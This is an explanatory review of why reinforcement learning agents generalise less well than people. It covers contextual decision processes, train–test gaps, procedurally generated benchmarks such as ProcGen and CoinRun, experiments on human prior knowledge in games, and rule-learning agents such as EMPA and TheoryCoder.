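# Why reinforcement learning agents generalise less well than people, and what meta-learning and varied training environments change

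## What does it mean for an agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, lists Atari games, StarCraft II, the magnetic control of fusion plasmas and the navigation of stratospheric balloons among the field's successes, but notes that the resulting agents typically do not transfer to settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in. An agent generalises when it does well in situations that were not part of its training. People generalise fairly well. Someone who has learned one video game, for example, can usually cope when the colours change or a new level begins.

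At each step in a small grid maze, an agent receives an observation, such as the walls within two cells of its position, and picks an action: up, down, left or right. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new position and a number, the reward. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the exit, and that each run (an episode) ends at the exit or after 100 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so leaving in 12 steps gives 100 − 12 = 88, and never leaving gives −100. In longer tasks, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which can stay at 1 in the maze, so that the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

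The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the agent moves at random at first. Occasionally it reaches the exit by chance, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the moves of that run more likely. After a bad run, it makes that run's moves less likely. The agent receives only a score, often long after the turn that mattered, and is never shown the correct move, so it needs a great many runs to separate the useful turns from the pointless ones.

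An observation normally shows only part of the world. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the hidden state of the world from the agent's internal state, which the agent updates after every observation and passes to its policy. In a maze, the world state includes every wall, while the internal state might hold only the corridors the agent has seen so far. An agent with such a memory can learn about a maze while walking through it.

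### From one maze to many

An agent that trains in a single maze could score 88 every time by memorising twelve moves. To find out whether it can solve mazes, a tester needs a collection of them and a notation for what differs between one and the next. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied the notation. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T giving the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The contextual version adds a set of contexts C and assigns a whole decision process to each context c:

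M(c) = (S, A, Tᶜ, Rᶜ, ρᶜ), for every c in C.

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of environments that have the same possible states and actions but may differ in how the environment responds to actions, the rewards it gives and where the episode begins. The context might be the random seed used to generate a maze, the friction of the floor or the position of the exit. It stays constant during an episode. Hallak and colleagues had websites in mind, where a visitor's age and device influence what the visitor clicks on. The site may not have this information, but it can try to infer it from the clicks.

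Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the observations depend on the context as well, and divided the contexts into one set for training and another for testing. Write J(π, K) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in a set K. Then

train–test gap(π) = J(π, K-train) − J(π, K-test).

ProcGen is a suite of arcade-style games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents train on 200 levels of each game and are tested on the full range of levels.

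Kirk and colleagues describe weaknesses in the formula. A policy that presses buttons at random does equally badly on the training and test levels, so it has a perfect gap of zero. The gap also shrinks, for reasons unrelated to the agent, if the test levels happen to be easier. They recommend judging agents by test performance first and using the gap as a supplement, mainly for someone who wants assurance that an agent will perform about as well after deployment as it did in training.

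### The train–test gap and the human–agent gap

The train–test gap compares an agent with itself. The human–agent gap is the difference between people and agents in success, or in experience needed, on the same unfamiliar task. A common way to put the success part on a scale is the human-normalised score, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) defines as

(agent's score − random player's score) / (person's score − random player's score),

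so that random play comes out at 0 and human play at 1. Below are invented returns for the maze. The narrow agent trained on 20 mazes and the broad agent on 20,000, and the person has never seen any of them.

| Player | Training mazes | New mazes | Train–test gap | Points behind the person | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | −65 | −65 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Narrow agent | 90 | 10 | 80 | 75 | 0.5 |
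| Broad agent | 57 | 55 | 2 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Person | – | 85 | – | 0 | 1 |

Training on more mazes cut the gap between training and test scores from 80 points to 2. The agent trained on more mazes still scores 30 points below the person, because its performance is consistent but mediocre across training and test mazes.

Real agents can also show the opposite combination, with a clear loss between training and test but, by one measure, no human–agent gap in success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Atari games and tested them on altered versions, mostly meant to be easier. Every agent's score fell significantly over the whole set of variations, but one agent, IMPALA, still averaged above the expert human score.

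Such comparisons depend on whose score is used as the human baseline. *Object-Centric Attention* kept the original human scores for altered games, assuming the changes would hardly affect an expert, but acknowledged that testing people would be the correct method. Blüml and colleagues tested 128 people. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. The agents had trained for 200 million frames. The researchers avoided professional gamers because they might do well at any game and so reveal little about adapting.

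The gap between people and agents also includes this difference in practice time. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and programs played ten new games with a budget of ten lives. The median participant solved nine of the games, while Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, solved no levels at all. Because the algorithm never mastered anything, this result doesn't reflect a gap between training and test performance. The participants also had a lifetime of other experience to draw on. Another program solved all ten games by building an explicit model of each one and reasoning about what it would learn from each experiment.

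### New draws and new ranges

A test's difficulty depends on where its contexts lie relative to the training contexts. Suppose the maze program makes training grids between 8 and 12 cells wide. A new seed gives a maze the agent has never seen, but its settings are still within the training range, while a maze 25 cells wide is outside it. Researchers call success within the training range interpolation and success beyond it extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a test measures interpolation if every test value falls within the training limits, even when the test contexts are kept separate from the training contexts.

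When an environment has more than one setting, a test can fall between interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues imagine a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values the agent has met separately but never together, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation. Some settings, such as enemy type, have no order, so nothing lies between the training values and any unseen value falls outside them.

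An early study, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), compared interpolation with extrapolation on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each task had three versions. The Deterministic version kept the physical parameters at their defaults, the Random version drew each from an interval around its default, and the Extreme version drew them from intervals on either side of the Random one. Extrapolation was harder than interpolation. Ordinary algorithms trained on varied parameters interpolated fairly well, and better than two methods designed for generalisation.

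A generator that accepts only a seed does not allow this kind of experiment, because the researcher cannot choose to make the maze wider or the floor more slippery. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that combine automatic generation with settings the researcher controls.

### First attempts and later ones

Zero-shot generalisation is performance on the first attempt at an unseen task, and few-shot adaptation is improvement over a few attempts. Suppose the person and the broad agent each get ten tries at one new maze. The person's score rises from 85 to 92 as they learn the way. The agent's weights are frozen and it carries no memory from one try to the next, so its score stays at 55, and the gap grows from 30 points to 37.

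In some tasks, even the best agent cannot do well on average on its first attempt. Biedenkapp gives a simple example with two actions and two contexts, each labelled 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 if it matches. When the context is hidden and both are equally common, no policy averages more than 0.5 on the first try. But that try reveals the context, so an agent that remembers the result can switch actions after a reward of 0 and earn 1 on every later try. Hallak and colleagues noted more generally that each new episode brings some unavoidable loss until the agent has identified the context. A low first score can therefore reflect missing information rather than a poor agent, and we need the later scores to distinguish the two.

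What counts as one attempt is partly a convention. Kirk and colleagues count an agent as zero-shot even if it adapts within its single test episode, for instance by remembering which corridors were dead ends. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates zero-shot performance from adaptation by timing. It measures the change in performance immediately after the environment changes, before the agent has learned from the new conditions, and then how long performance takes to recover and how much of it returns.

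The three families of agent in this field differ in whether and how they can learn from a first attempt at a task. Networks trained from scratch on one domain start with random weights, and their policy typically stops changing when training ends. Meta-trained agents have practised on many tasks (meta-reinforcement learning) so that they can adapt to a new one using memory, without changing their weights. Language-model agents are large language models that repeatedly observe and act, and developers may train them further by reinforcement learning. They have knowledge from text and can keep a record of earlier attempts.

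*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes language-model agents as rapidly closing the gap with people on interactive tests, which score both success and how few actions it took. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared such agents with college students over repeated episodes of unfamiliar games. The top student reached a higher best score than any model or method in the comparison, but that is a demanding standard, and the typical student may not have met it. After a lower-scoring episode, the students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, against 22% for the agents. The agents did better where a game called for long action sequences or precise calculation.

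### Six kinds of change

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. Researchers classify these shifts in different ways. Kirk and colleagues divide them into changes in starting state, dynamics, observations and reward. Their survey excludes other players, though they acknowledge that one could model them mathematically as part of the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues use the same four categories and add changes in how a machine executes the policy, such as rounding its numbers more coarsely, which alter the agent rather than the world. The six kinds below are based on what a player would notice.

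| Change | In the maze | In a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The grey walls turn green | Blüml and colleagues recoloured objects in Atari games |
| Layout | The walls stand elsewhere | They gave Ms. Pac-Man a different maze |
| Dynamics | The floor is icy, and a step may carry the agent two cells | Wibowo and colleagues made stationary obstacles move one cell per step |
| Interface (observations and controls) | The "left" and "right" buttons swap | They shifted the agent's field of view by one cell in both directions |
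| Goal or reward | A key now earns the points, and the exit earns none | They cut the reward for the target from 10 to 1 and raised the cost of moving |
| Other players | A second walker starts to block corridors | Blüml and colleagues froze the Pong opponent while the ball travelled towards the agent |

The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp. Wibowo and colleagues classify a static change of colour as a change in the starting state and a moved camera as a change in observations, whereas Kirk's survey classifies visual variation as a change in observations. Swapping the buttons leaves the set of actions the same, so it is formally a change in dynamics, although to the player the controls have changed.

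We should distinguish these kinds of generalisation because success at one does not carry over to another. Wibowo and colleagues changed one component at a time in a 30 × 30 grid while agents went on learning, using one of two standard algorithms, DQN or PPO. When the obstacles began to move, the DQN agent returned close to its earlier success rate, while the PPO agent recovered little. When the field of view shifted, DQN's success rate dropped sharply and PPO's only slightly. This was one small grid with five runs per condition, but the same researchers found a similar reversal in published results for a simulated robot hand, where the policies did no further learning. Under severe colour changes, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate, compared with about 64% for a rival, SGQN. Under severe changes of camera position, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%. These percentages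 are approximate because the researchers estimated the training scores from published graphs.

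## How much do agents lose when their environment changes?

An early measurement of the loss used Breakout, the Atari game in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) trained A3C, then a leading deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on the standard game and tested it on four variations without further training. The first raised the paddle a few pixels. The second added a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around. The third had a group of bricks that vanished when the ball hit them and reappeared somewhere else. The fourth had no bricks and three balls to keep in play, so the player could only lose points, by dropping a ball.

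The researchers compared A3C with their own program, a Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and plans its moves from them. The program works from a list of objects rather than from pixels, so they also trained a version of A3C whose input marked where the objects were. These are the average scores per episode:

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
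|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Raised paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network did about as well with a raised paddle or an extra wall as in standard Breakout. A3C scored far lower, but we can't tell how much it lost because its score on the standard game is missing. It had trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what Blüml and colleagues later gave their Atari agents, so it may have been weak before anything changed. Its results were also erratic, with a standard deviation of 20 points around a mean of 0.60 when the paddle was raised.

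### Memorised mazes

A3C had trained on a single layout of Breakout. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) varied the number of training layouts and tested agents on separate ones. In their mazes, an agent had to collect two objects worth 1 point each, avoid two worth −1 each, and finish by picking up a key worth 0.1, so a perfect run scored 2.1. An agent that ran out of time after 200 steps lost a point, so one that moved at random scored below zero on average.

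They also ran a version in which good performance on new mazes was impossible. In each training maze, every object's reward had an even chance of switching sign, and the switches stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. A diamond might add a point in one maze and subtract one in the next. The objects' values didn't carry over between mazes, so an agent could score well only by remembering individual mazes. The results below are for the simplest layout, an open room of 9 × 9 cells, and average the three runs with the best training scores.

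| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Scrambled rewards: training | Scrambled rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent had a perfect training score, but test scores ranged from slightly below zero to perfect. Agents needed between 1,000 and 10,000 training mazes to close the gap, even when the maze was an empty room. Test scores were lower in mazes with obstacles or long corridors. In one unseen maze with corridors, an agent trained on ten mazes picked up the nearest object and then stayed in the same corner until time ran out. When the rewards were scrambled, the networks could memorise 1,000 mazes well enough to play them almost perfectly, although there was no consistent rule about which objects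 to collect.

Atari researchers were already adding randomness to games to guard against memorised play, for example by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their training mazes, repeating the previous action a quarter of the time, and the agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly on the training ones. A memorised route can still work despite small disturbances, so the researchers recommended testing on separate levels even when the game is random.

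### How many levels close the gap?

For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a simple platform game called CoinRun to measure overfitting, which means learning the particulars of the training levels instead of skills that work on others. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past pits, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the right end. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also on an unlimited supply. They repeated each experiment five times with new training sets and compared two neural networks, a small one from early Atari research and a deeper one from IMPALA. The scores below are percentages of levels solved.

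| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, an agent had practically mastered them but failed on a third of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, a deeper network brought the gap in success rate between training levels and new ones below 2 percentage points, while a small network needed 16,000. With only 100 training levels, the deeper network had no advantage.

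The number of levels needed also depends on the game. The same researchers trained agents in random mazes where only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around the agent was visible, so it had to remember where it had been. Training on 16,000 levels was enough to close the gap in CoinRun, but agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of training mazes and 87.5% of new ones. The gap fell below 1 percentage point only at 64,000 mazes.

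In a larger version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the averages were 11.7 and 11.4. With an unlimited supply, both rose to about 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the higher training score to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum because skills learned on one level help with others.

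Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced ProcGen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether this pattern held beyond a few games. Its 16 games include a harder version of CoinRun, mazes, a space shooter and a heist in which the player collects keys to open locks. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps per game on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 training levels.

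A second experiment imitated the way Atari agents usually train. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next when they finished one and returning to the first when they failed. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that generalised.

Training separate agents on many different numbers of levels takes too much computation to do routinely, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended that ordinary comparisons use 500 training levels on the hard setting or 200 on the easy one. They chose 500 because it was near the point where generalisation begins to appear. A large gap between training and test performance on the standard ProcGen test is therefore partly a result of how few levels it uses for training, and the same algorithm might have almost no gap if it trained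 on more.

Scores for the games are on a common scale, where 0 is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best achievable score.

### Agents that learn from recordings

All of these agents practised in the game itself. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns from a fixed set of recordings of another player, which is useful where practice would be dangerous or expensive. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) recorded one million steps of play by fully trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each ProcGen game. They trained six kinds of agent on the recordings and tested them on 100 other levels.

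All six offline methods scored below PPO on both the training levels and the new ones. The best was behavioural cloning, the simplest method, which trains a network to copy the recorded action in each situation. It still did best when the researchers mixed in recordings of a player half as good, although the more elaborate methods are meant to make better use of imperfect play.

Most of the methods worked well when trained on recordings from a single level, and with expert recordings they came close to PPO in most games. The difficulty came from learning many levels at once. The methods were weak on their training levels too, so their low test scores reflect incomplete learning as well as poor transfer. Using recordings from more levels improved performance on new levels, but adding more recorded play without adding levels did not.

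*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) improved on these results by using recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and then training agents inside its predictions. The method favours the most informative imagined situations as starting points for practice. It outperformed leading offline algorithms on unseen levels in all seven ProcGen games tested. Its scores were up to 56% higher in Jumper, a platform game, and 38% higher in Maze than those of agents trained on imagined episodes of fixed length without this selection.

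### More levels in 2026

The best ProcGen score for 2025 or 2026 is hard to name because researchers use the benchmark to measure different things. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the usual split between training and test levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports evaluation scores on the 200 training levels, so a high score there would not show that an agent can handle new levels.

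*Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, November 2026) measured the effect of extra training levels outside ProcGen, in Super Mario Bros. It trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned points for progress and for finishing. "Runners" had no other reward, while "collectors" also earned points for coins and power-ups, and "killers" for defeating enemies.

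The runner's win rate on unseen levels rose from 9.1% with 100 training levels to 64.8% with 50,000, and the collector's rose from 20.2% to 85.5%. The killer's reached 82.3% with 10,000 levels but fell to 68.0% with 50,000. All the agents trained for the same total number of steps, so those with more levels spent less time on each. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer's riskier style needed more practice per level.

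These win rates are inflated because a level counted as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts. They also cover only test levels, so they show that agents handled new levels better, but not how far performance fell from training to test.

### Comparing agents with a random player

If an agent averages 4.4 points on its training levels and 2.9 on new ones, the gap of 1.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent with no skill would score. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore compares trained agents with a random player on the same levels of eight ProcGen games. The random player presses each of the 15 buttons with equal probability. The agents had trained with PPO on 200 easy levels.

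Keshari also examined how the agents choose their actions during a test. A policy network usually gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. The choice hardly matters if the network gives "left" a probability of 0.99, but it can change the agent's play greatly if "left" has 0.15 and "up" has 0.14.

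The table gives average scores on unseen levels after 8 million training steps. Its last column is the train–test gap with sampled actions.

| Game | Random player | Agent, sampled actions | Agent, most probable action | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
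| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, the agent scores five times as much as the random player if it samples its actions. If the same network always takes its most probable action, it scores only about half as much as the random player. A likely explanation is that an agent with a slight preference for a useless move repeats it indefinitely, whereas sampling eventually picks a different move. Keshari considers this plausible but did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, however, the agent did better by always taking its most probable action in all six runs.

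The Miner and Heist agents had almost the same train–test gap, 1.55 and 1.54, but the Miner agent had skills that worked on new levels, while the Heist agent did no better there than the random player. The Heist agent reached the gem on about 29% of new levels and the random player on about 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. With sampled actions, five of the eight agents were clearly better than the random player on new levels. The BigFish and BossFight agents also had higher averages than the random player, but there were too few runs to be sure they were better.

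Keshari then trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps. In Heist, the score on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, well above the random player's 3.54. The score on new levels rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, still close to the random player's 3.15, so the gap between training and new levels grew from 1.54 to 3.94.

Longer training may not fully explain that change, because the shorter runs used 16 parallel copies of the game and the longer ones used 256, which also changed how much experience went into each update of the network. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, 2026) found that PPO can stop improving when it gathers too little experience between updates, and that running more parallel copies can prevent this. The 8-million-step agents may therefore have been weaker than their training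 time suggests.

These agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on ProcGen's common scale on new levels and only 0.25 on their training levels. They trained for about a third of the standard 25 million steps for easy levels, without the usual rescaling of rewards. Most results come from six runs per game, all with PPO. Better-trained agents often have stronger preferences among actions, so it would matter less whether they sampled an action or took the most probable one. The Heist result may be more general, since Keshari estimates from a graph in the original ProcGen paper that its agents also ended near the random player's score on new easy levels.

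The study weakens conclusions that depend on the gap alone. In Heist, for example, two network designs had clearly different gaps after 25 million steps, but both scored close to the random player on new levels, so the smaller gap is poor evidence of better generalisation. Keshari also checked the published code of 12 earlier ProcGen projects. All 11 that tested on new levels sampled their actions, though nine did not set this explicitly when testing. None used different procedures to measure training and test scores, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong.

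Despite this criticism, the main finding about training levels still holds because it doesn't depend on the gap. In the original CoinRun experiment, the deeper network's success rate on new levels rose from 67% to 98% as the number of training levels grew. But in the later ProcGen version of CoinRun, the random player earns 3.28 of a possible 10 points, so it reaches the coin on about a third of easy levels. If random play was similarly successful in the original game, some of that 67% required no skill.

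Beating a random player is a low standard. Keshari's agent scored 5.72 with sampled actions in the same easy version of CoinRun, well above the random player. But a policy trained without seeing the screen scores about 5, according to Cobbe and colleagues, presumably because running and jumping to the right often reaches the coin.

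## Why do people learn new games so quickly?

People start a new game already knowing a lot about other things. They expect keys to open doors and monsters to be dangerous, and they assume that objects that look alike will behave alike. A prior is something a learner knows or assumes about a task before any experience of it, and a network with random weights has hardly any priors.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps by stopping players from using parts of it. They built a platform game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that each removed certain cues, usually by redrawing the graphics, but kept the same shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody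 played more than one. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but they didn't know the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings masked: objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
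| Meanings swapped: harmful objects look pleasant | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As the "empty space" version, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden among meaningless blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Familiar pictures helped players work out what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. Players were slower with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, taking 6.1 minutes instead of 4.3 when the monster and spikes looked like coins and ice cream.

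More general assumptions mattered even more. A plain block still stands out from its background, so a player who doesn't know what it is can go and find out. When the researchers covered the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing, players could no longer tell which objects to investigate and took 7.7 minutes. Similarity between objects was almost as useful. A player who couldn't tell ladders from empty space could find one by trial and error and then recognise the others by their texture. When every ladder and platform had its own texture, players couldn't do this, and their time rose from 4.7 to 7.6 minutes.

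With all the visual cues masked, players moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game, much as overfitted agents memorise mazes. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty, especially given the 30-minute limit. Knowledge of physics and controls also helped, but less. Players took about 3 minutes when the researchers either turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys.

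### Does prior knowledge explain the whole gap?

To check whether the altered graphics were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested an agent that should have had no prior knowledge for the changes to disrupt. The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one and gave the agent an extra "curiosity" reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. People finished this smaller game in about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with disguised graphics. The agent needed about 4 million actions with either version.

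Masking meanings, objects or climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers think this happened because the agent used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the screen and so treats similar-looking things similarly. Even this agent had one useful prior, which came from the design of its network. The results are averages of only five successful runs.

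The experiment is good evidence that people's speed depends heavily on what they already know, but it doesn't show that prior knowledge accounts for the entire gap. In the smaller game, people made about 3,000 actions a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes of the fully masked game comes to about 60,000 actions, which is still far fewer than the agent's 4 million, even though the masked game was larger. This is a rough comparison between different games, but it suggests that people had other advantages. They may have learned more from each attempt. They also still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow moves the character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they found the game extremely hard to finish themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

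Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed the rewards hidden in the empty space. A player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning a game by working out its rules

A player who knows that objects matter still has to find out what they do and use that information to win. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), a program built to do this in a way that resembles human learning. EMPA uses theory-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent forms an explicit theory of the game's causes and effects, written as a set of rules, and plans with it.

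EMPA writes its theories in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a simple programming language for Atari-like games. A description in this language has three parts. It states how each type of object moves by itself, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game in a win or a loss. EMPA scores a possible description θ by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ).

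The last term is the probability of the description before play begins. EMPA gives every description the same starting probability, so only the accuracy of each description's predictions matters. Suppose EMPA is comparing two rules for blue blocks, one saying that the player can push them and the other that they kill the player. The player walks into a blue block and the block moves. If the first rule gave this event a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01, this one collision raises the first rule's probability from 50% to 99%.

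EMPA can learn this fast because it is built on the assumption that objects of the same type always behave the same way, so one collision between objects of two types reveals almost everything about how those types interact. It explores by planning routes that bring together types of object it has not yet observed touching. When the player picks something up, EMPA tests the player's interactions again, since a door that blocked the way before might open for someone carrying a key. It also tries removing every object of a given type, in case that wins the game.

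EMPA plans by searching through sequences of moves, which it simulates using its current best theory. A win may be dozens of moves away, so the search also rewards partial progress, such as collecting one of several diamonds or moving closer to the next. A long-range search starts with a limit of 1,000 simulated states, and EMPA doubles the limit if it finds no good plan. After every real move, it compares the outcome with its prediction and makes a new plan if its character, or a dangerous object nearby, is not where it predicted.

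### EMPA and people on 90 games

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. They drew all objects as plain coloured blocks and shuffled the colours between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster, much as in the version of the platform game with masked meanings. Players still had the two cues that had mattered most in the platform game experiment, because objects stood out and those of the same colour behaved alike.

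The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, or about 1,600 times less.

EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those. In one game, Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA and the median person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and had not won the rest after a million. It also typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times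 before learning to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA touched them only a few times.

The obvious objection is that EMPA already had the right vocabulary. The researchers wrote the games in VGDL, and EMPA looked for rules in a subset of the same language. It also received a list of objects and their positions, while Double DQN had to work from images. The researchers also told EMPA which object it controlled and which were walls. They say it could have worked these out with more computation, but acknowledge that the method might do less well in a world that doesn't fit its vocabulary.

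But the vocabulary alone was not enough. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random moves, or removed its credit for partial progress, it failed in many games, about as often as Double DQN. The results show that a program with suitable concepts can learn about as fast as people if it also explores and plans well. They leave open how a learner could acquire those concepts.

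### Having a language model write the rules

VGDL can describe little beyond what happens when two objects collide, but in the puzzle game Baba Is You, the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Forming the phrase "rock is flag", for example, turns every rock into a flag. TheoryCoder, which Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, can handle such games because it writes its theory in Python, a general-purpose programming language. It takes up to ten random actions, then prompts a language model to write a program that predicts what each action does. When a plan fails, it gives the language model the wrong predictions and prompts it for a correction.

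TheoryCoder solved Sokoban and Push Boulders 1, two games EMPA had done poorly on, with one request to the language model for each. One level of Baba Is You took four corrections. Pushing a rock into a patch of goop should remove both. The language model's first correction removed only the rock, the second made the goop disappear in the wrong circumstances, the third was irrelevant, and the fourth got the rule right.

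The program still depended on people for its more abstract concepts. For Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into holes, the researchers supplied the idea of storing one box at a time without getting another stuck. They argue that people also bring such ideas to a new game. That is plausible, but the objection to EMPA still partly applies, because someone has to choose useful concepts for every new kind of game.

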